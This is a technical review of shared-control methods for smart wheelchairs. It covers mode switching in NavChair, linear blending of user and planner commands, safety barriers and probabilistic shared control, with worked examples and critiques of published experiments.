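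The simplest remedy is an override. LUCI has a button that temporarily suspends its protection, and Loke and colleagues could connect this button to an external switch within the user's reach. REACT has its own button, which in one arrangement turns off deflection for 30 seconds but leaves LUCI's speed limits on. An override is less helpful to someone who can't remember what the button does, or who would press it at the wrong moment.

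A designer could instead reduce the stopping distance whenever the chair moves very slowly, but the chair would then also come closer to people's shins. Levine, Bell and Koren planned a separate "close approach" setting that could not operate at the same time as ordinary obstacle avoidance. It would let the user reach the desk if either the user or the software switched it on at the right time.

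## Switching between modes of assistance

A clearance that is sensible in the middle of a room can make a doorway impassable. NavChair is 63.5 cm wide, and its developers tested it on an 81.3 cm (32 inch) gap, the width of the narrowest doorway that counted as accessible in federal buildings under American rules of the time. A chair centred in that gap has 8.9 cm to spare on each side. If the software always kept the chair 15 cm from obstacles, it would need a 93.5 cm opening and would stop in front of this one. The chair would fit if the minimum were always 8 cm, but it would also pass that close to people's feet.

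Many designers have given their chairs several modes. Simpson's (2005) review, *Smart wheelchairs*, found that general collision avoidance was the most common mode. Some chairs had separate modes for following walls, passing through doors and docking at furniture, because these tasks often conflict with keeping a good distance from everything. Separate modes let a designer tune the chair for each task, but either the user or the software has to pick the right mode in time.

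### NavChair's three modes

General obstacle avoidance is NavChair's default mode, and it gives the software the most control over direction. It uses the histogram method with a wide parabola, so the chair can turn well away from where the joystick points. It also treats every detected object as if it exerted a repelling force on the chair at five points on the frame, and adds up these forces to adjust the path.

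NavChair's door passage mode turns off the repulsion and narrows the parabola, so the chair keeps close to the user's chosen direction. The high obstacle density at both door posts steers the chair towards the middle of the opening, and the chair slows as it approaches. This mode reduces the user's speed but gives them more control over direction than the default mode does, whereas Simpson's review describes door modes in general as reducing both speed and control.

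In automatic wall following, the chair uses the sonar sensors facing the wall to steer along it, and the other sensors to check for obstacles ahead and on the far side. This mode uses neither the histogram method nor the repulsion. The user only has to point the joystick roughly along the wall, and the software does the fine steering. If the user points the joystick in a different enough direction, the chair leaves this mode and goes that way.

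### The door-width experiment

Simpson and colleagues compared general obstacle avoidance with door passage mode by having one able-bodied driver steer through a door of adjustable width, ten times in each mode at each width. Door passage mode got the chair through much narrower gaps, and it succeeded 70% of the time at 32 inches. With no assistance, the chair could get through a gap of 25 inches, its own width.

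Seven successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate is 70% and each attempt is independent, a user who has to pass through three such doors would get through all of them on the first attempt only about a third of the time.

Failures typically happened when the chair approached the door at an angle. The user then had to back up and try again, but NavChair had no rear sensors, so someone who struggles to reverse gets the least help from the mode right after it fails. The default mode did worse at the same door, which is good evidence that NavChair needed a separate door mode. The experiment is weak evidence about the chair's intended users, because the only driver was able-bodied and did better with the software off.

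### Choosing a mode from sonar and a map

NavChair's software can choose the mode itself. It combines sonar evidence with the chair's location on a topological map, which records places and the connections between them but not distances. A Bayesian network, a way of organising uncertain evidence so that a computer can apply Bayes' theorem to it, combines the two. For a mode H and evidence e, the theorem is

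Pr(H | e) = Pr(e | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(e)

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability that H is the right mode before the software considers the sonar readings. Pr(e | H) is the likelihood, the probability of getting those readings if H is the right mode. Each decision has five steps:

1. The software calculates how probable the latest sonar readings would be with and without a door in front of the chair. It does the same for a wall at the side.
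2. It finds the chair's location on the map and looks up the prior for each mode there.
3. It converts the evidence about doors and walls into a likelihood for each mode, using stored tables of how often the sonar should find a door or a wall when that mode is right.
4. It multiplies each mode's prior by its likelihood, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. It selects the mode with the highest probability.

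Suppose the sonar detects something that looks like a doorway. The invented numbers below show what happens when it gets the same readings in the middle of a large room and beside a door marked on the map.

| | General obstacle avoidance | Door passage | Wall following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the readings | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prior in the room | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
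| **Probability in the room** | **50%** | **37.5%** | **12.5%** |
| Prior beside the door | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| **Probability beside the door** | **9.8%** | **88.5%** | **1.6%** |

The same sonar readings switch the chair to door-passage mode when it is beside the door but leave it in its default mode elsewhere in the room. This is useful because a gap between two cabinets can produce sonar readings similar to those from a doorway.

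The method depends heavily on locating the chair correctly. The software gives one location a probability of 1 and every other location 0, so if it picks the wrong location, it uses that location's priors and gives no weight to the correct ones.

It also depends on the people who fill in the tables. They set the probabilities by hand for a particular building and task, and have to revise them when either changes. With three modes, a map of 20 locations needs three tables of 60 numbers. A small change can switch the mode. In the room, raising the prior for door passage from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowering the one for wall following by the same amount would be enough.

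Frequent switching would make the ride uncomfortable, so the software limits how often the mode can change. If the first choice is wrong, this limit delays the correction. For example, if the chair had to stay in each mode for two seconds, it could travel a metre at 0.5 m/s before switching to the right one.

Simpson and colleagues report two experiments in which this selector chose modes better than one using sonar cues alone and compared favourably with a human expert. They give no error rates, so it is hard to tell how often the chair would be in the wrong mode. They had not yet formally tested NavChair with the people it was designed for.

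### Adding evidence from the user

Sonar and maps can't show what the user wants. Levine, Bell and Koren had already pointed out that a door in front of the chair doesn't mean the user wants to go through it. Bell, Levine and colleagues (1993) made the same point with a desk in *An Identification Technique for Adaptive Shared Control in Human-Machine Systems*. A chair approaching a desk should dock if the user wants to work there and steer around it if the user is going past, but the surroundings are the same in both cases.

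One proposed method disturbs the chair's motion slightly and measures how the user corrects it. In a test, two people drove a simulated wheelchair through hallways and rooms as fast as they could, with a time penalty for hitting the walls. A model predicted the joystick's position from its recent positions and the recent disturbances. When the prediction error changed enough, the software inferred that the driver had moved between a hallway and a room. For the two drivers, it was right 80% and 86% of the time in rooms, and 94% and 92% of the time in hallways. It mistook hallways for rooms only as the driver entered or left a room.

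In later tests with five people, Levine, Bell and Koren found that NavChair's own steering corrections could serve as the disturbance, so the software didn't need to add any. But sonar can distinguish a hallway from a room without the user. It is harder to determine whether a person wants to dock or pass, and these results don't establish that the method can do it. In 1998, Simpson and colleagues still listed a user model as a future addition to the selector.

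PAM-AID is a robotic walking frame described by Lacey and MacNamara (2000) in *Context-Aware Shared Control of a Robot Mobility Aid for the Elderly Blind*. An earlier version had a manual and an automatic mode. Users found the automatic mode easy but had difficulty understanding when to change modes. The new version used a Bayesian network to estimate what the user wanted from the type of corridor, any doors and the switch the user was pressing (forward, left or right). If the switch didn't fit the surroundings, the frame could either act on its estimate or stop, explain the problem and wait.

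Five partially sighted women aged 67 to 95 tried the frame in a Dublin nursing home, with it set to intervene readily. On average, they rated it 4 out of 5 for helpfulness in noticing mistaken input. Those with poor vision valued it most, especially for turning at the end of a corridor. Those who could see fairly well complained that it stopped them cutting wide corners. A shared frame therefore needs different settings for different people. The software allowed for this, but the trial used the same setting for everyone.

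### Who chooses on other chairs

Designers of other chairs have divided the job of choosing a mode in several ways. The table draws on Simpson's review.

| Chair | Assistance | What determines the mode |
|---|---|---|
| VAHM (Metz, France) | Driving to a place on a map, wall following, obstacle avoidance | The user |
| RobChair (Coimbra, Portugal) | Collision avoidance, wall following | The user |
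| TinMan (KISS Institute, US) | Adjustable obstacle avoidance | The user, with a dial |
| Wheelesley (MIT, US) | Indoor and outdoor navigation | The software |
| Rolland (Bremen, Germany) | Wall following, turning in place, replaying a taught route | Landmarks or sensor readings |
| TAO (Applied AI Systems, Canada) | Collision avoidance, door passage, wall following | Interaction between simple behaviours |

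TinMan's dial sets the amount of help with obstacles. *A Brain-Controlled and User-Centered Intelligent Wheelchair* (2024) also reports that the project had three manual control modes. A dial is easy to understand, and its setting doesn't change unexpectedly. But it requires a spare hand, or an extra command from a user who may have only four commands. Levine, Bell and Koren rejected purely manual selection because some of NavChair's intended users could not operate another input.

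Wheelesley's choice between indoor and outdoor modes is easier to automate than the choice between docking and passing, because it depends on where the chair is and not on what the user intends. Rolland's designers first used landmarks to trigger mode changes, and their second prototype used sonar and an estimate of distance travelled. This suits a route the user has already taught the chair, but landmarks don't indicate when the user wants to go somewhere else.

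The TAO wheelchair has no central component that selects a mode. It uses a subsumption architecture, in which simple behaviours link sensor readings directly to movement and combine to produce more complex ones, such as passing through a door. This design needs no table of probabilities, but it makes the chair's turns harder to explain to a user or an assessor. Any chair that changes its behaviour automatically can leave the user unsure what it is doing.

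### The wrong mode at the doorway

In the doorway-and-desk case, NavChair's selector would probably choose door passage mode if the map showed the door. Pointing the joystick towards the desk would not change that choice, but it would still affect where the chair went, because door passage mode guides the chair through the opening only while the user points roughly at it.

As a simplified calculation, suppose the obstacle density is 1 towards the doorway and 15 in every other direction, including the desk's. With the narrow parabola from the earlier example (k = 0.02), the chair heads for the doorway if the joystick points within about 26 degrees of it. The desk is 45 degrees away, so the chair follows the joystick. With the wide parabola (k = 0.005), the limit is about 53 degrees, and the chair turns towards the doorway. On these numbers, the user is better off in door passage mode, even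 though the software chose it for the wrong reason. The calculation leaves out the default mode's repulsion from the door posts, which could also push the chair away from the doorway.

Someone using NavChair's voice control could have more trouble. "Hard right" turns the chair about 20 degrees, which is still within the 26-degree limit, so the chair would head back towards the doorway. The user would have to repeat the command quickly or say "rotate right" and wait until the chair faced the desk. If the chair had already entered the doorway, the user would need to reverse out without rear sensors. SIRIUS, a Spanish chair in Simpson's review, could retrace its recorded path out of a tight place such as a bathroom, so this mistake would be much easier to undo.

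None of NavChair's three modes is for docking, so a user who reaches a desk can't park at it properly. In 1998, Simpson and colleagues still described a close approach mode as future work. The German chair OMNI and the Spanish chair Siamo had docking modes.

If NavChair had a docking mode, it would still need a way to decide when to use it. The sonar readings from a desk are the same whether the user wants to dock or go past, so the two modes would have equal likelihoods and the choice would depend on the priors. The chair would then try to dock every time it came to that desk, or never. A docking button would be more reliable, but if the user can't press one, the software has to use their joystick input as evidence of what they want.

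## Averaging the user's command with the planner's

A chair with modes changes its behaviour in jumps. Linear blending, the weighted average of two commands, allows any division of control in between:

motor command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × planner's command

The formula, in which α is the planner's share, applies to both speed and turning rate. Suppose the user asks for (0.8, 0), which is straight ahead at 0.8 m/s, and the planner computes (0.4, 0.2), a slower curve to the left. If α is 0.25, the chair moves at 0.7 m/s and turns left at 0.05 rad/s. If α is 0.75, it moves at 0.5 m/s and turns left at 0.15 rad/s. When α is 0 or 1, one side has all the control, so *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) treats switching as a special case of blending.

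The method is popular. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) lists eight wheelchair papers that use it. The method works with nearly any off-the-shelf planner, and the designer has only one number to set. The arithmetic takes almost no computing power. The chair moves smoothly as long as α and the two commands change smoothly.

### What sets the planner's share

According to Trautman, much of the research on shared control consists of new rules of thumb for setting this one number. Designers have based it on factors such as the smoothness of the motion, the user's reliability and confidence in the planner's path. A system from Málaga uses efficiency, a score for how smooth, direct and safe each command is.

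A common choice is to give the planner more control near obstacles. As their benchmark in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues set the planner's share to α = exp(−c × clearance), where clearance is a distance to obstacles scaled from 0 to 1. They tuned c to give the planner very high control near obstacles. If c is 5, for example, the planner's share is under 1% at full clearance, 29% at a clearance of 0.25, 61% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.

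The formula has a weakness because it uses the clearance along the planner's path, not the user's. If the user is driving at a pillar and the planner has found a wide, clear way round it, clearance is high and the planner's share is low. The formula works better in a tight corridor, where every path has little clearance.

Other designers base α on how confident the software is about the user's goal, or on how far the two commands differ. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for a robot arm, reducing the planner's share along a smooth S-shaped curve as the distance between the user's target and the planner's grows. This helps if the planner has the wrong goal, because the user regains control by steering away from it. It works poorly when the user hasn't seen an obstacle,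 because the planner loses influence just as it steers around the obstacle. A single number has to reflect both whether the user's command is safe and whether the planner has the right goal, and those can call for opposite settings.

On the CoNav Chair, Xu and colleagues average two paths instead of two motor commands. One path comes from the user's joystick signals, and the other is the planned route to the destination. The more signals the user sends within a set time, the more weight the user's path is meant to get.

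However, the printed formula for the user's weight, 1 − e^k, where k is the number of signals, can't be right. The weight should lie between 0 and 1, but the formula gives 0 when k is 0 and about −1.7 when k is 1. A negative weight would bend the path away from where the user is steering. The correct formula isn't clear from the earlier papers, because Xu and colleagues print the same one in their paper on the chair's design, and *Socially-Aware Shared Control Navigation for Assistive Mobile Robots in the Built Environment* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, does too.

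The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. The formula 1 − e^(−k) would give the user 63% of the weight after one signal, 86% after two and 95% after three. Even with that correction, counting signals seems to suit a joystick better than a latched sip-and-puff switch, whose user may send one command and then wait.

### Two safe commands and a collision

Suppose a pillar stands 1.5 m ahead, and the chair will hit it if their centres come within 0.5 m of each other. The user and the planner both command a forward speed of 0.5 m/s, but the user commands a right turn at 0.6 rad/s (ω = −0.6) and the planner commands a left turn at the same rate (ω = 0.6). Either command alone would take the chair past the pillar with 38 cm to spare. Averaging them with equal weights cancels the turns, so the chair drives straight ahead and hits the pillar after two seconds.

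The weights don't have to be exactly equal for this to happen. To miss the pillar, the chair must turn left or right at 0.25 rad/s or more. With the same two commands, if the planner's weight is between about 29% and 71%, the chair turns too slowly and hits the pillar.

Trautman points out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. If the user's and planner's weights are close, the chair may crash. If the planner's weight is much larger, the planner overrides a user's choice that was already safe, and if the user's weight is much larger, the user gets hardly any help. Trautman also proved that averaging is generally not the best compromise when there is more than one good way through.

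This happens because the safe commands here are left turns and right turns, and the average of a left turn and a right turn can be one of the unsafe commands between them. If the user and the planner had chosen the same side, the average would have been safe too.

If the user doubled the request to 1.2 rad/s at the start, the chair would turn right at 0.3 rad/s, which is enough to avoid the pillar. But if the user takes one second to notice the problem, the chair is only 1 m from the pillar and has to turn at 0.67 rad/s. To get that turn against the planner's command, the user would have to request 1.93 rad/s, more than the maximum of 1.57 rad/s on Carlson and Demiris's wheelchair. Letting go of the joystick doesn't stop the chair, because averaging a stop with the planner's command gives the planner's curve at half speed. A blended chair therefore needs a separate rule that stops it when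 the user lets go.

Trautman ran no experiments, and the evidence on how often averaging causes collisions is mixed. Guler and colleagues had ten people steer a simulated robot arm in virtual reality, moving three cubes into a basket through clutter. Collisions tended to increase when the software blended in a planner's command without a safety check, though the group was too small for firm conclusions. In a wheelchair simulator, however, Ezeh and colleagues found that blending reduced collisions for people driving with a head array or a sip-and-puff switch. One likely reason is that their planner aimed for a point 1 m away in the direction of the user's command, so the two commands would seldom have pointed in opposite directions.

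### Checking the blended command

The obvious remedy is to check the average before it reaches the motors, as Argall's chair does. Guler and colleagues add a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot can use up its remaining distance from an obstacle. The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues uses a simple version. If a wheelchair has 1 m to spare and may use at most 20% of what is left in each step, it can move 20 cm closer, then 16 cm, then 12.8 cm, and in principle it never uses up the whole metre.

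The barrier reduces collisions but does not eliminate them. Guler and colleagues ran their arm through a shelf-like frame on a route that deliberately clipped the edges. Collisions averaged 44 per run when the software ignored obstacles and 17 with the barrier. Some contact remained because the software approximates the motion in small steps. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which keeps the machine in states where a safe command always exists. This would prevent a wheelchair from entering a dead end too fast to stop.

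A check can also make the ride rougher. With moving obstacles, the barrier roughly doubled the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at the robot arm's hand, from 2.8 to 5.9 m/s³. This isn't a problem for a robot arm, but it might be for a person with poor trunk control.

A check would keep the chair from hitting the pillar but could leave it stopped in front, with the two turns still cancelling out. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in an older method that treats the joystick as a force on the robot, where the robot can freeze when the forces balance. Averaging paths doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a path halfway between one to the left of the pillar and one to the right goes through it. Their planner therefore follows the averaged path only as far as its obstacle constraints allow.

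Of the combinations that Guler and colleagues tested with people, the barrier without blending had the fewest collisions. Some participants preferred no assistance at all, and others preferred blending with the barrier. So once a chair has a good safety check, preventing collisions is not much of a reason to average commands. Averaging is worth adding only if it makes the chair easier to drive, for example by lining it up with a door.

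### Giving the planner full control near obstacles

Alternatively, α can rise to 1 as the chair nears the pillar, so that only the planner's command counts. That is safe if the planner is right about the obstacles, but the chair goes left when the user wanted to go right. This may not matter to someone who is just crossing a lobby, but it matters a good deal to someone heading for a lift on the right.

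The planner's share also has to pass through intermediate values as it rises. The chair might turn right at first, then straighten out and swing left across the front of the pillar. A planner that keeps recalculating would probably switch to the right-hand side once the chair had moved that way, but one that sticks to its first route would not.

Averaging works least well when the user wants to get close to something. A nearby desk raises α, the planner's weight, just as a pillar does, so the user has the least control during the last few centimetres of parking.

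### Blending with a guarantee

*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) averages the probabilities of choosing each movement instead of the movements themselves. If the user would certainly turn right and the planner would certainly turn left, equal weights make the chair turn right half the time and left half the time, instead of going straight as it would if the movements were averaged.

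Their example is a wheelchair crossing a room to the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about at random. The room is a grid of 8 × 8 squares, and the method has four steps:

1. A person steers the simulated chair, and the software uses the recorded commands to estimate how likely that person is to choose each movement in each situation.
2. The designer sets a target, such as a 70% chance of reaching the exit without a crash.
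3. The software changes the person's probabilities as little as it can while meeting the target.
4. It works out what the planner must contribute, given its weight in each situation, to produce those new probabilities.

The estimated chance of reaching the exit safely was 54.6% for one of the five participants alone, 90.6% for the planner alone, and 74.7% for the blend, which met the target. A later method by Cubuktepe and colleagues met the same target while changing none of the person's probabilities by more than about 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for the earlier method. The calculation took 31 seconds for this room and 28 minutes for a 20 × 20 grid, but it is done before the drive, so the software only has to average numbers while the wheelchair is moving.

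The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the user is. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,060 demonstrations to be 99% sure that the estimated chance of success is within 5 percentage points of the true one, which is a lot to ask of someone who tires easily. The method also assumes that people don't change how they drive in response to the help, though they surely do. A guaranteed 70% chance of success still allows three failures in ten trips. A designer can set a higher minimum, but the software then has to alter more of the user's choices.

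Random choice has its own drawback for the user, because the same push on the joystick can produce different movements at different times. That might be tolerable in a grid simulation but would be unnerving in a real chair. For a wheelchair on sale today, a final safety check seems more practical because it needs no model of the user.

### Half a turn towards the desk

In the doorway-and-desk case, the planner's command is (0.5, 0), straight towards the doorway, and the user's is (0.5, −0.5), the curve to the desk. With α = 0.5, the chair receives (0.5, −0.25), half the turn the user asked for. It follows a circle of radius 2 m instead of 1 m, so it misses the desk and reaches the wall 27 cm to the right of the doorway's centre, roughly where the door frame is.

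To follow the original curve, the user has to request twice the turning rate, 1 rad/s. If the planner's share were above about 68%, even the full turning rate of Carlson and Demiris's chair would not be enough. The user could instead start turning 1.73 m from the wall rather than 1 m, but would have to know in advance that the software's prediction will be wrong. These figures assume that the planner keeps commanding the chair to go straight ahead. A planner that corrected its course would steer back to the left as the chair moved away from the doorway, and the user would have to request an even sharper turn.

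A user can't push harder on a head array or a sip-and-puff switch, which could indicate only eight directions in Ezeh and colleagues' simulator. If the user asks to turn right on the spot at 0.5 rad/s, averaging that with the planner's command gives (0.25, −0.25), which happens to be the 1 m curve to the desk at half speed. This works here, but someone who needed to turn on the spot in a cramped bathroom would roll forward into the washbasin unless a safety check stopped the chair.

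The rule for setting α changes the outcome. If the planner's share depends on closeness to obstacles, the door frame and the desk both raise it, and the user loses control where they need it most. If the planner's share depends on disagreement, it falls as the user steers away from the doorway. A planner that takes its goal from the user's command, like Ezeh and colleagues', would head towards the desk from the start, but it would help less if the user wanted the doorway and could only point roughly at it.

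## Choosing the safe motion closest to what the user wants

In probabilistic shared control, the planner lists several motions it rates as safe, and the chair carries out one of them, chosen partly for how close it is to the user's command. The chair therefore never mixes a left turn with a right turn, which is how averaging can fail at the pillar. Trautman set out the theory in the same paper that criticised averaging, and Ezeh and colleagues built a simplified version for wheelchairs.

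### Three factors

The software compares pairs. Each pair combines a motion the user might intend, h, with a motion the planner might make, r, and its score is the product of three factors:

score = p(h | input) × p(r | surroundings) × exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ)

The first factor is how likely the intention is, given the input. Ezeh and colleagues took joystick commands literally. Head arrays and sip-and-puff switches offer few directions, so the researchers treated a turn command from these devices as a range of possible turns centred on the one indicated, with a wider range for sip-and-puff. They took "straight ahead" literally, because otherwise the chair turned when the driver clearly wanted to go straight.

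The second factor is how good the planner's motion is. Ezeh and colleagues used the Dynamic Window Approach, a standard robotics method. It finds the combinations of speed and turning rate that the chair can reach in the next time step without a collision. It scores each combination on how well it points the chair at the goal, how far away the nearest obstacle is and how fast the chair moves.

The third factor, the coupling term, equals 1 when the two motions are the same and shrinks as they differ more. With a large γ, it shrinks more slowly, so the motions can differ more before the term becomes small.

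The chair executes r from the highest-scoring pair. The user's command therefore influences which motion the chair makes, but never goes directly to the motors. Trautman's full version compares whole future paths and predicts how pedestrians and the chair will make room for each other. Ezeh and colleagues' version chooses only the next command.

### Around the pillar on the user's side

Suppose the chair is again moving at 0.5 m/s towards a pillar 1.5 m away. The planner finds two safe turns and rates the left one slightly higher. The user uses a joystick to ask for a right turn of 0.4 rad/s. The value of γ is 0.1.

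| Planner's turn (rad/s) | Planner's weight | Difference from user's command | Coupling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (left) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| −0.6 (right) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The right turn wins by a factor of about 80. An equal average of the user's command and the motion the planner ranked highest would be a left turn of 0.1 rad/s, which is too gentle to miss the pillar. The user's command of −0.4 rad/s would have cleared the pillar by 20 cm, but it was not on the planner's list, so the chair turns more sharply than the user asked. A longer list would allow a closer match.

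The choice can change abruptly. With these numbers, the chair goes left if the user steers straight ahead, but right if the user asks for more than about 0.03 rad/s to the right. A slight tremor could therefore switch the command from a full left turn to a full right turn, whereas an average would barely change.

Raising γ raises the switching point. If γ is 1, the chair goes right only if the user asks for at least 0.34 rad/s in that direction. If γ is 2, the threshold is 0.68 rad/s, so the chair goes left despite the user's request for 0.4 rad/s to the right. Trautman argues that the rules of probability replace the rules of thumb designers use to set the planner's share in a blend, but they do so only partly, because someone still has to choose γ and the planner's weights. Ezeh and colleagues tuned both by trial.

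An unreliable input device has the same effect as a larger γ. If the user's possible turns follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each planner motion's best score is the same as if the input were taken literally and γ were replaced by γ + σ². With σ = 0.5 rad/s, this replaces the example's γ of 0.1 with 0.35 and moves the switching point from 0.03 to 0.12 rad/s. The higher switching point filters out small errors but also makes small, deliberate corrections less likely to succeed.

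The planner's list should also include stopping. With only the two turns available, the wheelchair would drive left around the pillar when the user let go of the joystick. If the list included a stop with a planner's weight of just 0.05, the software would choose it, because stopping exactly matches a released joystick.

### Linear blending as a special case

Trautman proved that this method gives the same result as linear blending under two restrictions, provided the coupling term has the form above. The software must take the user's input literally, and the planner's options must form a single Gaussian, or bell curve. The proof is short:

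1. Because the software takes the input z literally, h equals z and the first factor has no further effect.
2. The planner's options form a bell curve with centre m and variance s², so the score of a motion r is proportional to exp(−(r − z)²/2γ) × exp(−(r − m)²/2s²).
3. This product is highest where (r − z)/γ + (r − m)/s² = 0.
4. Solving for r gives (1 − α)z + αm, where α = γ/(γ + s²).

The last line is the blending formula, and α is the planner's share. If γ and s² are both 0.1, α is 0.5.

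The proof also explains the failure at the pillar. A single bell curve centred on the left turn scores motions gradually lower the further they are to its right, so it cannot represent a band of collisions in the middle with another good option beyond it.

A second theorem covers cases where the distribution over the user's intentions or the planner's options has more than one peak. Averaging then generally fails to give the best combination of agreement with the user, safety and efficiency, because it uses only the highest peak of each distribution. This holds for any coupling term.

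However, "optimal" here means having the highest joint probability in Trautman's model, which is the quantity the probabilistic method maximises. The result also assumes that the model describes the user correctly and that all the planner's peaks are safe. It does not predict how often a blended chair will crash. Trautman accepts that averaging works well when the user's and planner's first choices are close, but considers this the exception. This may be quite common on a wheelchair whose planner takes its goal from the user's command.

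Trautman's *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) went further and concluded that the method would work as well as any other possible approach. It supports this with theorems and thought experiments, not tests on a machine.

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, object that many practical versions still represent the user's intention as one bell curve around the current input, and that these often reduce to linear blending. Ezeh and colleagues' chair does represent intention this way, and it has no memory of where the user was heading a moment ago. The objection about linear blending applies less to the chair, because its planner can keep options on both sides of an obstacle. Song and colleagues instead learn a model of the user from recorded movements, and *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) extends the approach to robot arms.

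### The simulator study

Ezeh and colleagues recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30. Participants sat in a stationary wheelchair and used its controls to drive a virtual one along a corridor with several tight places, across an open space and through a narrow doorway. They tried a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch, each with no assistance, linear blending and probabilistic shared control. For each of the nine combinations, they had up to ten minutes' practice and then did one run of about five minutes. Three people could not complete the course with the sip-and-puff switch, so the analysis covered the other ten.

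The table gives the average number of collisions, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Input device | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff | 29.00 ± 22.50 | 9.40 ± 14.06 | 5.36 ± 3.47 |
| Head array | 8.55 ± 8.09 | 1.33 ± 0.71 | 2.20 ± 1.32 |

With these two devices, both kinds of assistance significantly reduced collisions without significantly increasing the time taken. Neither significantly improved driving with the joystick, probably because able-bodied drivers could already manage well.

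The study doesn't establish that the probabilistic method is better than blending. The probabilistic method had fewer collisions when users steered by sip-and-puff but more when they used the head array, and Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods' overall performance as similar. In the sip-and-puff runs with blending, the spread in collision counts was larger than the average, which suggests that a few bad runs account for much of the difference. The study also compared the probabilistic method with only one blending formula, the one based on clearance.

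The reported averages of 5.36, 8.55 and 1.33 collisions can't come from ten drivers with one run each, because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. The first two figures would fit eleven runs and the third nine, so the groups may not have been as balanced as the paper states.

Leaving out the three people who couldn't finish makes the comparison fair across devices, but it also removes the drivers who struggled most, and those drivers were the participants most like the people who need this kind of help.

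The drivers' opinions were split too. With sip-and-puff, they rated the probabilistic method significantly more useful than no assistance, with blending in between. With the head array, they generally preferred blending and felt they became skilful with it sooner. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that blending may be easier to learn because it restricts the chair's motion less. Perceived workload didn't differ significantly between types of assistance on any device.

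### Other tests and a model of the driver

Many of the same researchers had already tried an earlier version of the method with a joystick. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reported that it was safer than blending, particularly for novices. Ezeh's doctoral thesis, *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, which included simulated and real-world tests with end users, concluded that the method was safer for difficult tasks and hard-to-use devices. These results fit the sip-and-puff figures. The method seems most useful when driving is hard, which is a narrower benefit than Trautman's theorems might suggest.

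Related work puts more effort into modelling the driver and the chair. *Probabilistic Shared Control for a Smart Wheelchair* (Teodorescu, Zhang and Carlson, 2019) proposed a framework based on a stochastic model, which describes behaviour with probabilities. *AssistMe* (Teodorescu and Carlson, 2022) used three such models of the driver. The "expert" avoids trouble, the "naughty child" tends to accelerate towards obstacles, and the "blind driver" behaves the same whether or not an obstacle is there.

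For each type of driver, the software calculates the expected time until the chair stops safely near an obstacle, given its current distance and speed. One table of these times took about 24 hours to compute on a laptop, but the chair then only has to look up the time. If the time is below a chosen threshold, the software reduces the forward speed and the turning rate in the same proportion. The chair slows down but follows the same curve, so it never turns left when the user asks for right. Teodorescu and Carlson present this as a practical answer to the conflicts that Trautman described. But because the chair keeps to the user's curve, it can't steer around the pillar for someone who hasn't seen it.

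Four able-bodied researchers experienced in driving the chair tested the system. They had to weave between cardboard boxes, collect four stickers one at a time and bring each one back.

| | No assistance | Earlier rule-based system | AssistMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 112 s | 150 s | 137 s |
| Total collisions | 2 | 1 | 0 |

AssistMe was faster than the team's earlier system for all four drivers, but all four were fastest without assistance. Unassisted driving still scored best with a five-second penalty for each collision. AssistMe would match it only if the penalty were about 50 seconds, which might be reasonable for hitting a person's leg but not for hitting a cardboard box. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant, and experienced drivers had little to gain from assistance.

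### Only as safe as the planner

The chair executes only motions from the planner's list, so Ezeh and colleagues can guarantee safety to the extent that the planner's commands are safe. This is an advantage over an unchecked average, but the planner's commands still have to be made safe, and the virtual chair did hit things.

The researchers blame the collisions on the planner's map, which divided the floor into cells about as large as the clearance the chair needed in the tightest parts of the corridor. If each cell is 5 cm wide and the chair has to pass 5 cm from a wall, placing the wall one cell too far away on the map will make a motion that scrapes it look safe. Smaller cells would help if the sensors were accurate enough to fill them correctly, but they would take more computing.

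A planner can also be too cautious. Trautman's 2016 paper describes a robot heading for a service lift through a crowd waiting for a different lift. The operator hears the chime, knows the crowd is about to clear and steers straight ahead. A blended system with a collision check ignores the command, moves to the side and gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. The probabilistic method still considers a route through the crowd, with a low probability, and the operator's command is enough to select it.

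This is a good argument against rejecting every command that looks unsafe at the moment. It also shows that a motion this method treats as "safe" may depend on a prediction that the people will move. If they don't, the wheelchair still needs something to stop it.

### Getting the desk onto the list

In the doorway-and-desk case, the user asks for (0.5, −0.5), the curve to the desk. If the planner considers only the doorway, its list might be limited to driving straight and corrections of up to 0.1 rad/s either way. The chair would choose the largest correction to the right and reach the wall about 10 cm to the right of the doorway's centre. Steering harder would make no difference, because the chair is already using the closest motion on the list. In this respect the method is worse than averaging, where a user with a joystick could reach the desk by asking for twice the turn.

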